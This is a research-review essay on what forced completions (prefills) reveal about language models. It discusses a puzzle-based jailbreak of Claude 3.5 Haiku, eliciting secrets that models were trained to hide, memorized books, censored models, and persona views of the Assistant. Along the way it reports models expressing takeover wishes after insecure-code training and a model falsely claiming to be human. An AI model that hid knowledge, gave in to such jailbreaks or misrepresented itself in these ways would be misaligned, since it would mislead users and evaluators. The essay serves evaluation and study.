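*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives one such account, based on a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The user disguised the name of a weapon as a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon, but did not force any of the model's words. The model solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence that began to answer, and then refused in the next sentence, which opened with "However".

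The researchers traced the response with attribution graphs, which map how the model's internal features contribute to each output token. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can often match to a concept. The graphs indicated that the model assembled the weapon's name letter by letter, without first representing the whole word. After it wrote the name, two features related to harmful requests were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength in a plain version of the request. The model produced the next few words mainly by copying and following grammar.

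Those words restated the request, and the features for it rose to about 80% of their usual strength. The model now represented what the user was asking for, but it had only about a 5% chance of stopping there and refusing. A few words later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving details. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it nearly always continued the list until a comma or the end of the sentence.

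At the sentence break, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote "However". To check this, the researchers switched off the new-sentence features. When they held the model's attention patterns fixed (attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones), the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they let attention change too, it kept complying. The sentence break therefore seems to matter, but largely through attention, which the method doesn't trace.

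Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the case as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Features that favor coherence push the model to finish a sentence even when other features already mark the request as one to refuse. If so, the rest of that sentence is evidence of fluency, not endorsement. The next sentence is better evidence of the model's disposition toward the request, because grammar then allows a change of direction. A tester who forces half a sentence and scores only the next few words may be measuring little more than the model's tendency to finish sentences.

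Fluency can also sustain a refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings, Chen and Lindsey asked the same model how to detect a bomb, with the letters of "bomb" spaced out. The model refused this harmless request and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. According to the graph, the opening words "I do not provide" pushed the model toward naming something it would refuse to help with. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the model correctly named bomb detection. This effect may also help explain why base models refuse so reliably after a forced apology.

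But grammar can't account for every harmful continuation. When Qi and colleagues forced the original Llama model to start with 20 tokens of a harmful answer, more than half of the results were harmful. Most full answers contain many sentence breaks where the model could have stopped. The tracing evidence also comes from one small model and a few prompts, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

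### Foreign text in ordinary use

A defender of forced tests can reply that models constantly process text they did not write. A coding agent reads files, error messages and web pages, and G. and Lindsey note that such material alternates with the agent's own words throughout a task. If off-policy text made behavior uninformative, almost nothing an agent did would count as evidence about the agent.

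The reply succeeds against the broadest version of the view. But forced text appears as the model's own words, which a file or a web page usually does not, and post-training gives the assistant's turn a special status. A model's uncertainty about the next token depends both on who wrote the preceding text and on whose turn it appears in. The experiments by G. and Lindsey did not cover long agent tasks, so how models handle constant switching between their own text and text written by others remains an open question.

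In ordinary use, even the assistant's turn often contains words the model did not write. Developers sometimes write part of a reply or pass a conversation from one model to another. Sampling also produces odd openings. A sentence with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will open about 100 of every million replies to the same prompt. The value of a forced completion as evidence depends on how often deployment produces a similar state, whoever wrote the words that led to it.

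### Measuring how unfamiliar a prefix is

A tester can also choose a prefix that the model might well have written. Being off-policy is then a matter of degree, and the excess of surprise over entropy measures it, either as the total E or as an average per token. The invented figures below, in nats, compare three prefixes of 25 tokens:

| Prefix | Average surprise | Average entropy | Excess per token | Total excess |
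|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled by the model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Model's own answer to a different question | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Text by another author | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 30 |

In the second row, all the excess comes from the first token, which has a surprise of 6 where the entropy is 1. The off-policy opening "Haggis is" is roughly like this, because the choice of food is unexpected but the text after it reads normally. In the third row, every token contributes some excess. The average excess measures how foreign a passage is throughout, and the total measures how unlikely the model is to produce it. A total excess of 5 nats makes a passage about 150 times less probable than one whose surprise matched its entropy.

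Average surprise per token is noisy over short prefixes. Suppose the model has two options at every step, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The surprise of its own samples then has a standard deviation of about 0.66 nats per token. Over 25 tokens, the error in the average is 0.66/√25, or about 0.13, so chance could easily produce an excess of 0.20 but not 1.20. Over 100 tokens, the error falls to about 0.07, and even an excess of 0.20 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

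A prefix with low surprise may still not affect the model as its own words would. Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to token probabilities and had it write likely sentences to insert into the blackmail reasoning. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. One possible reason is that the most probable sentence is often bland and has less surprise than the model's own samples usually do. A tester should therefore aim for surprise close to that of the model's own samples, rather than the lowest possible, and check that the content fits the context.

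Small departures can also add up. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the same questions, started the model's reasoning with the opening sentences of the selected reasoning, and let it continue. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more sentences, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model did not immediately abandon the supplied reasoning, presumably because each step looked reasonable. A low average excess would not reveal this kind of steering, and the total might reveal it only over a long passage.

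Resampling avoids the problem because every step comes from the model in the context under test, but a tester needs about 10,000 samples to get one reply with a 1-in-10,000 opening. Wang and colleagues note that prefills appeal to evaluators because they reach rare states without waiting for the model to produce them. Where resampling is impractical and token probabilities are available, a tester can compare several prefixes that lead to the same situation, use the one with the excess closest to zero, and report that excess alongside the rate of harm.

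## The view that forcing reveals knowledge but not inclination

Someone can accept that a forced opening is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behavior and still use one to find out what the model has stored. The tester chose the opening, so on this view it shows nothing about what the model would choose to say. But if the continuation contains accurate information that was in neither the prompt nor the opening, either the model guessed it or it came from the model's weights.

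### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues based their hidden-word experiment on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, each with its own secret word, on conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user never guesses the answer. The secret word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

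When the researchers asked for the word, no model revealed it. They then forced the start of a sentence announcing the secret and let the model finish. 15% of the models named their word at least once in ten attempts when no conversation came before the forced text, and 70% did after three turns of the game. Across all individual attempts, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 57.5%.

The higher figure is hard to interpret because by then the conversation contained hints. The researchers showed the trained models' hints to Gemma 3 12B, which was never trained on the secrets, and it guessed the word in 54.5% of attempts. The hints must have come from the trained models' weights, so those models had stored something about the word. But the forced sentence may only have led them to guess the word from their own hints, as another model could. Giving the same conversation and forced sentence to the original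 Gemma 2 9B would help settle this.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried forced openings on a wider range of secrets. Some of their models played the word game again. Another, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text, but would not reveal them. Two more denied knowing the user's gender, though one gave advice suited to a woman and the other gave advice suited to a man. For example, the researchers trained one to recommend 18 mg of iron a day and the other 8 mg when a user asked the same question without mentioning gender.

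In each trial, a smaller model read the output and guessed the secret. The figures are percentages, except those for the encoded instruction, which are similarity scores out of 100. The last column gives the range across ten openings on a separate set of practice questions, which the researchers used to choose the best opening.

| Secret | Direct question | Best forced opening | Ten openings in practice |
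|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the game | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0 for all |
| Encoded instruction | 13.4 | 95.9 | 98 to 100 |
| User's gender | 50.5 | 95.5 | 44.6 to 88.0 |

The ten openings for the gender models all meant nearly the same thing, but six of them scored below 60%, where chance is 50%. A tester who tried only one of those six could easily have concluded that the model had no information about the user's gender. Failing to force out an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

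The word game shows one way this can happen. After the forced opening, the model whose word was "gold" rarely refused. It often gave a wrong word, such as "secret", and occasionally gave the right word in another language. The researchers then asked for the word in each of 20 languages and forced the same English opening, which greatly increased the success rate. Asking in another language without a forced opening did not work. They suspect that training had suppressed the English token for "gold" but that the model could still access the concept.

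### Models that distort facts they have learned

Implanted secrets may be easier to uncover than what a model learns in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models whose developers trained them to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. These models often refuse or make false statements, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they have the knowledge.

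The researchers had one model write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them. To find the facts a good answer should contain, they collected 20 replies to each question from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. They kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times and a different company's model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. A grading model then checked which facts each new response stated or contradicted.

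The researchers' forced opening restated the question as the beginning of an answer. If the question was how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions, the reply began by saying that the policies had reportedly affected them. This gave the model almost no information beyond what was in the question. The researchers also tried a plain transcript without chat markers, in which the model wrote the lines of a character introduced as unbiased.

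| Model and method | Facts stated | Responses with a falsehood | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, question only | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, forced opening | 52.3% | 29.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, plain transcript | 53.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, question only | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, forced opening | 21.5% | 48.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain transcript | 29.2% | 29.4% | 5.1% |

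Forcing the opening brought out more facts from both models. In the smaller one, Qwen3-VL-8B, it also raised the share of responses containing a falsehood by 2.9 percentage points. This increase is within the margin of error and probably occurred because the model refused less often. Excluding refusals, the share was about the same, at 55% (45.4/82.4) for the question alone and 53% (48.3/91.0) with the forced opening.

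No method removed all falsehoods. The plain transcript came closest, reducing the share of responses containing a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6% in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Some of the remaining errors may not be due to censorship, since 3.9% of responses from the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini also contained a falsehood.

A forced opening can also fail to reveal much of what a model knows. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten responses to each question and counted the facts that a model stated more often than it contradicted. Qwen3-VL-8B met this standard for 26.5% of the facts with the question alone and 36.7% with the forced opening. After they trained the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, the share rose to 73.2%. The training examples did not contain the facts, so the model had apparently stored about twice as many as it stated with the forced opening.

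### Books continued word for word

The clearest evidence of storage comes from long exact quotations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took a passage of 100 tokens, supplied the first 50, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this with a new passage starting every ten characters through the book. As with scoring multiple-choice answers, the model didn't need to write anything, because the probability of the exact continuation, p, is the product of its probabilities for the 50 tokens.

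Because the probabilities of all 50 tokens are multiplied together, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The researchers counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. Common phrases are this predictable for a few words at a time, but original prose almost never is for 50 tokens in a row, because an author could have continued most sentences in many ways.

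To check this, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. They report detailed results for one novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of their threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book in Llama's training data. Phi 4 passed the threshold only for widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible.

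The results for Llama 3.1 70B are hard to explain by chance. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 90.9% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43.3%. The researchers got the model to reproduce nearly the whole book from only the first few words of the opening chapter. The same model had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, another novel in its training data. Longer prefixes revealed more memorized text, but the gains levelled off, and large parts of some books never passed the threshold, since even an 800-token prefix cannot bring out text that the model has not stored.

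### Comparing with a model that lacks the information

In all of these experiments, the inference depends on what would have happened if the model had not had the information. A forced statement is evidence of knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would have been less likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio measures how much less likely:

LR = P(statement | prefix, model has the information) / P(statement | prefix, model lacks it)

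Suppose an auditor suspects a model of hiding the word "lantern". After a forced opening, the model outputs "lantern" in 60% of attempts. Given the same prompt and opening, a control copy of the model from before the suspect training outputs it in 2% of attempts. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30. If the auditor had put the odds that the model was hiding this word at 1 to 10, one "lantern" answer would raise them to 30 to 10, or a probability of 75%. If the control had output "lantern" 50% of the time, the ratio would be 1.2 and the answer would barely change the odds.

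Both probabilities in the ratio are conditional on the prefix, so the ratio doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write the prefix itself. That likelihood matters a great deal for claims about ordinary behavior, and its absence from the ratio is the main argument for treating knowledge and inclination separately. A prefix that the model would write once in a trillion replies can still produce good evidence of what it has stored, as long as the control model receives the same prefix. However, a very strange prefix may confuse both models and push the ratio toward 1.

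A proper control for memorized text requires training a second model without that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected passages that a model completed exactly, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. With a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

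Since the original model completed all of these passages, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.40 = 2.5 against the first control and about 100 against the second. Much of the first control's success came from near-copies and fragments that the first filter had missed. The remaining completions were of predictable text, such as counting sequences, which a model can continue without having seen them. Which ratio to use depends on the claim. For whether a particular document was in the training data, 2.5 is the better guide, because the model could have learned the passage from a near-copy elsewhere. It makes little difference which copy the model learned from if the question is what it has stored.

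When nobody can afford to train a second model, a tester can compare texts instead. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, pair text from before a model's training cutoff with similar text from after it, which the model cannot have memorized. If there are N of these control texts, and the score of a text is the probability the model gives it, then

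p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected text) / (N + 1)

With 999 controls, none of which scores as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is 0.001. If the controls are comparable to the passage, a tester who claims memorization only at that level will wrongly claim that the model memorized a text it never saw in at most one in a thousand tests. A high p-value doesn't show that the model has forgotten the passage or never saw it, since a different prefix might have led the model to produce it.

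### Right answers without knowledge

**The prefix may supply the answer.** In an extreme case, the prompt contains a sentence and asks the model to repeat it. In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 texts that OLMo 2 32B Instruct had seen in training and 3,000 that it had not. It repeated both kinds equally often, so the likelihood ratio was 1.

A prompt can also leak the text in ways that are harder to spot. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a study reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Its researchers prompted the models with plot summaries about half as long as the original excerpts, requested 100 versions of each excerpt, and counted any run of five matching words. They removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the summary. But a summary that lists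 the events in order still makes many short phrases easy to guess, and the study had no control to measure how many. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine.

**The prefix may presuppose something false.** Suppose a tester forces a reply to begin "Australia moved its capital from Canberra to". The model will probably name a city, but that doesn't show it has stored a fact about the move. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku in the weapon example, it may be unable to correct the premise until the sentence ends, so the tester should let it write several more sentences.

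The forced openings for the gender models have a similar weakness. Several of them implied that the model had already determined the user's gender, so a model with no information might still name one. If an untrained model named each gender half the time, a trained model that was right 95% of the time would name the correct gender only 1.9 times as often (0.95/0.50). Training one version for each gender allows a better comparison. If the two versions made errors equally often, the female version would answer "female" about 95% of the time and the male version about 5%, for a ratio of 19. A model that just tended to name one gender, regardless of its training, would have averaged 50% accuracy across the two versions.

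**The model may guess correctly**, especially when the answer is short or predictable. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. For the next 10 tokens, it succeeded with 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of newer passages, a ratio of about 4. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, a ratio of about 18. The one newer passage it continued correctly for 50 tokens contained text that was in the training data.

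The censored models could also be guessing. A question about how policies affected a tradition suggests that the policies restricted it, so a model could say this without having learned anything about Xinjiang. It would be much harder to guess that "Tank Man" is a symbol of the Tiananmen protests. The most specific facts are therefore the best evidence that the model had the information all along, but counting how many facts a model states gives them the same weight as facts it could easily guess.

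### What "the model knows" can mean

Even a very high likelihood ratio shows only that a model has stored some information. People often mean more than that when they say someone knows something.

A model can store information that is almost impossible to extract. Cooper describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. The controls were new books by the same authors as the books under test, and their most predictable 50-token passages had probabilities between about 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ under Llama 3.1 70B. Compared with its own control book, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was memorized. Yet only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that a tester could expect to obtain exactly within 100,000 attempts, even after supplying the 50 tokens before each one. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95%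 chance of seeing it once.

In this sense, the model "knows" text that it will never write. It also might not be able to use the text for anything else. A model that recites a page may be unable to answer questions about it, just as a person may not understand a song they have memorized in a foreign language.

A stronger sense of "know" requires the model to combine the information with something new when it reasons. The censored models did this to some extent. Casademunt and colleagues showed them their own earlier responses, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the responses were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful responses and only 8.3% of its truthful ones, fairly close to the 89.8% and 6.1% for the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Judging an unfamiliar passage takes more than reciting a memorized one, although the model might have recognized the style of a censored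 answer as well as its errors.

The result depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B in the same conversation whether its last response had been inaccurate, it reported inaccuracies in 20.5% of the untruthful responses and 51.6% of the truthful ones. When they presented the same responses as another model's, it flagged 95.5% of the untruthful ones and 29.0% of the truthful ones. The model had information that helped it judge the responses when they were presented as another model's but not when it was asked about them as its own, so it makes little sense to say without qualification that it knew its answers were false.

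Someone might also mean that the model would act on the information when nobody asks about it, which some philosophical theories require of belief. The gender models meet this condition. Cywiński and colleagues gave them 400 two-choice questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender, with no clue to that gender in the question. The original model did little better than chance. The trained models did about as well as the original did when the researchers told it the user's gender.

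*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports stories that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote under an instruction to hide a secret word. Nobody had trained the model to hide anything. It usually wrote about lighthouse keepers, but in the one story where the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The secret appears to have changed the story even though the model never mentioned it, but with only one such story, this could be chance.

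The distinction between knowledge and inclination is clear for stored information but less clear for knowledge a model acts on, because acting on information is itself an inclination. A forced opening made the gender models state the user's gender, but it did not show that gender affected their advice. Qwen3-32B stated more facts after a forced opening, but more than a third of its responses to the question alone contained a falsehood. To find out whether a model acts on stored information, an auditor needs to give the model an ordinary task that depends on that information, such as recommending a daily amount of iron, without forcing any text.

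## Model or character: whose behavior is in question

"The model" can mean the network (the trained weights) or the speaker whose lines the network is generating, which in a chat product is usually the Assistant. People rarely need to separate the two, because in an ordinary chat the network generates the Assistant's lines and little else. But the same network can generate lines for many other speakers, and forced text can change which speaker it is generating. On a fourth view of forced completions, we have to specify which of the two we mean before we can say whether a continuation is "the model's own behavior."

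### Simulators and role play

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, drew this distinction for GPT models that had learned only to predict text. It calls the network a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam. If the student gets a question wrong, the mistake reflects on the student and not on physics, since another student under the same laws may get it right. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT belongs to the speaker that the prompt set up. The essay also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's similar suggestion that GPT-3 might be an engine for driving many agents.

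Janus rejects the idea that the network is a single agent that enjoys playing roles. An agent that wanted to predict text well would have reasons to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to resist being shut down. Prediction training rewards none of this, because nobody samples the network's outputs during that training or judges their consequences. The argument does not automatically apply to post-training, since reinforcement learning involves both.

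Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as something like an improvising performer who hasn't settled on one character in advance. At each point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object each time.

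In this picture, a forced sentence is like an answer that someone else gives on the chatbot's behalf. If an experimenter forces the reply "Yes, it's an animal" in a game of twenty questions, every later answer will fit an animal, though the chatbot might otherwise have ended up with a teapot. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a jailbreak shows that a base model can support unpleasant characters, but they deny that it exposes the model's true voice, because they think a base model has none. They are less sure about fine-tuned models, for which they say the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down.

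### The Assistant as a selected character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, extends this picture to models after post-training. While learning to predict text, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to individuate minds in language models, describes the result as a shift of weight toward the Assistant. The other personas remain available, and some, such as an "evil" one, can recur without being requested.

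Some of the evidence comes from training with unexpected side effects. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would have written the training example. Someone who adds security holes is probably malicious unless they were asked to, in which case they are following instructions.

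Forced text can work in a similar way, although its effect lasts only while the text stays in the context. The same researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and forced its reasoning to begin with a worry about revealing its secret goal. In the model's continuation, the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. More likely, the network filled in what an AI with a secret goal would want in fiction.

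### Whether anything beyond the character has agency

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. They define agency roughly as having preferences about the future and acting in ways that fulfill them, and they describe several places where it might be found.

At one extreme, the network is an agent with alien goals. Researchers picture it as a tentacled creature called a shoggoth, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take the mask off in unusual circumstances. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. Between these, a fairly simple mechanism called a router might select characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, a chatbot trained to hold people's attention could switch to a new character whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of the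 characters cared about attention.

There could also be a humanlike character behind the Assistant, such as an actor who distorts the part. Or the story might have a direction, as when a helpful character in a novel becomes corrupt without ever planning to. A continuation test that opens with several pages of invented misconduct might start that kind of story.

These views differ on what a harmful forced completion can reveal. If the network is a shoggoth, a strange opening might expose goals that don't show in ordinary chats. If the network is only an engine, the completion shows which characters it can write and what sort of opening brings them out.

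The evidence is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat markers, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. They see this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since they would expect a network with stable goals of its own to show them outside chats too. But some of the Assistant's preferences also appear in text that isn't the Assistant's. In another test, a user promised to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request to plan a mass poisoning if it landed tails. The model had to finish the user's sentence about how the coin landed, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the pleasanter task appeared across many variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails, whereas the base model usually gave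 the two outcomes about even odds. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect how the network writes other speakers.

Philosophers disagree about whether the characters are real enough to act. Jonathan Birch argues that a lasting character in a conversation is an illusion, partly because different data centers may process successive replies. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that characters exist in the conversation and not inside any one network. They compare a chat with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which a player called Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Roberta's beliefs and wishes explain everything the queen does, so the queen needs no mind of her own. They argue that the network behind a chatbot's character can't fill Roberta's role because it lacks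 a unified psychology, and that the best explanation of the character's behavior therefore attributes beliefs and desires to the character itself.

If Keeling and Street are right, a person who forces text helps to make the character, much as a user does in an ordinary chat. If Birch is right, "the Assistant did it" is never literally true, even when no text is forced. The phrase can still be useful shorthand for a pattern of behavior that developers train for and users rely on, so we can ask whether a particular continuation fits that pattern.

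### A baker in the Assistant's turn

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot how to keep bread fresh, and the developer forces the start of the reply, shown in bold:

**In my forty years as a baker, I** have never put a loaf in the fridge, and my wife has stopped arguing with me about it.

The example is invented, but it is an ordinary way to finish the sentence. The network produced the words about the wife, but they do not mean that the Assistant claims to be married, because the speaker is now a baker. The advice about the fridge may still be evidence of what the network has stored, since the baker and the Assistant use the same weights.

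A short calculation shows how a few words can change the speaker. For any possible speaker c,

P(c | prompt, prefix) = P(c | prompt) × P(prefix | prompt, c) / P(prefix | prompt)

Suppose that before the forced words, the speaker is the Assistant with probability 99.9% and a human baker with probability 0.1%. The baker would open with these words once in 10,000 replies, and the Assistant once in a billion. After the forced words, the probability that the speaker is the baker rises to about 99%. If the forced text had been "Good question", which both speakers were equally likely to say, the probabilities would not have changed. The formula describes the network's outward behavior and doesn't require the network to contain a list of characters. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it does.

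The calculation also shows why a change of speaker does not explain every jailbreak. An opening such as "Sure, I'm happy to help" is typical of the Assistant, so it does little to make the network write as a different character. Marks and colleagues expect the network to infer from such an opening that the Assistant is complying and to continue accordingly. If so, the harmful answer belongs to the Assistant as the network portrays it in that conversation. An opening in the voice of a boastful criminal makes a change of speaker much more likely.

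The speaker in the Assistant's turn can change without any forcing. When users ask a chatbot to repeat one word many times, the output sometimes breaks down into text that resembles the training data. When a message contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code, apparently because the brackets made the conversation look like part of a program. But a false claim to be human doesn't prove that the speaker has changed. A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such slips to the many human characters the network draws on when it writes the Assistant.

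### How firmly models stay in character

To find out whether the speaker has changed, a tester needs a measure that doesn't depend on how harmful the reply was. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed one for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive, and asked it 240 questions in each role. After removing replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged its internal activity to get a vector for each role. They also recorded its activity when it answered the same questions as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

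axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

The closer the model's activity during a reply is to the Assistant end of this axis, the more the model is behaving as the Assistant. Roles such as reviewer and consultant fall near that end, while roles such as bard and ghost fall near the other.

Lu and colleagues checked that the axis affects behavior by adding some of it to a model's activity or taking some away. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A version of the axis also exists before post-training. The researchers forced base models to begin with phrases such as "My job is to" and pushed them toward the Assistant end. The continuations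 described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose.

Post-training held the models only loosely near the Assistant's end. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. If recent text matters that much, a forced opening may also move a model quickly.

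The researchers had models answer an unrelated question in some role and then asked them a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel about equally far from the Assistant. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activity from falling below a typical level on the axis cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

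Stability is only one way the Assistant could have a special status in a network. The Assistant might need less introduction than other characters, or have internal mechanisms that no other character uses. It might even dominate the network. Its mannerisms could then appear in other speakers' lines, or the network could lose the ability to write anyone else convincingly. The network might also start preparing the Assistant's next reply while still processing the user's message. The coin test suggests another form of dominance, in which the Assistant's preferences affect what other speakers say.

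Researchers can look for dominance by the Assistant character by having a network write the user's turn. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the software always picked the most probable token, most models almost never wrote a message that responded to the answer, and often repeated the original question or carried on as the Assistant. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of real responses on school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 22%, but gpt-oss-120b's stayed at 0.1%. Some networks can therefore write a believable user message even when their most probable output isn't one.

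Informal trials on two other open models, with a handful of prompts and no measured rates, gave similarly mixed results. Qwen 3 32B could keep up a user's voice, including simplified English, although the style of its private reasoning sometimes appeared in the text. Gemma 4 31B tended to repeat one word endlessly or to start answering as the Assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found more systematically that better assistants make worse simulators of users. This would be expected if the Assistant were crowding out other characters. But a network with little training in writing users may also just be bad at it, and endless repetition looks more like a breakdown than like the Assistant taking over.

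### Can a character become an excuse?

Critics can object that talk of characters understates developers' responsibility. A company that releases a network also releases every character the network can write. If one of those characters tricks a customer into sending money, the customer has still lost it. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about role play, and warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under severe threat. Explaining harmful replies by character can also become circular. If every harmful reply is attributed to a character other than the Assistant, no evidence could show that the Assistant is unsafe.

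Identifying which character is speaking helps locate the fault, but the fault remains. Lu and colleagues distinguish building a good character from keeping the model in that character. When the Assistant itself gives dangerous help, the developer has built the character badly or left it unprepared for the situation. When a few forced words make the network write a criminal instead of the Assistant, the developer has failed to keep it in character. Both are failures of the product, whatever the law says about who is liable, but they need different fixes. Better examples of how the Assistant should behave may not help much if the network easily stops writing the Assistant.

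A tester has to decide what counts as a change of speaker before looking at whether the reply is harmful, to avoid circular reasoning. The Assistant Axis offers one way to do this. If a forced completion turned harmful while the network's activity stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis, it would be hard to blame another character. That explanation would be more credible if the activity moved far from that end before the harm began. However, the axis is an average over many roles, so it may miss a corrupted version of the Assistant that lies close to the original.

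Characters also show traces of the model that writes them. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which different models took turns playing the same personas. They could identify the model from the wording of the posts with 92% accuracy, and the persona with 33%. Because there were many personas, 33% is still 14 times chance. In simulations with four models, the model also explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a post received, compared with 5.6% for the persona.

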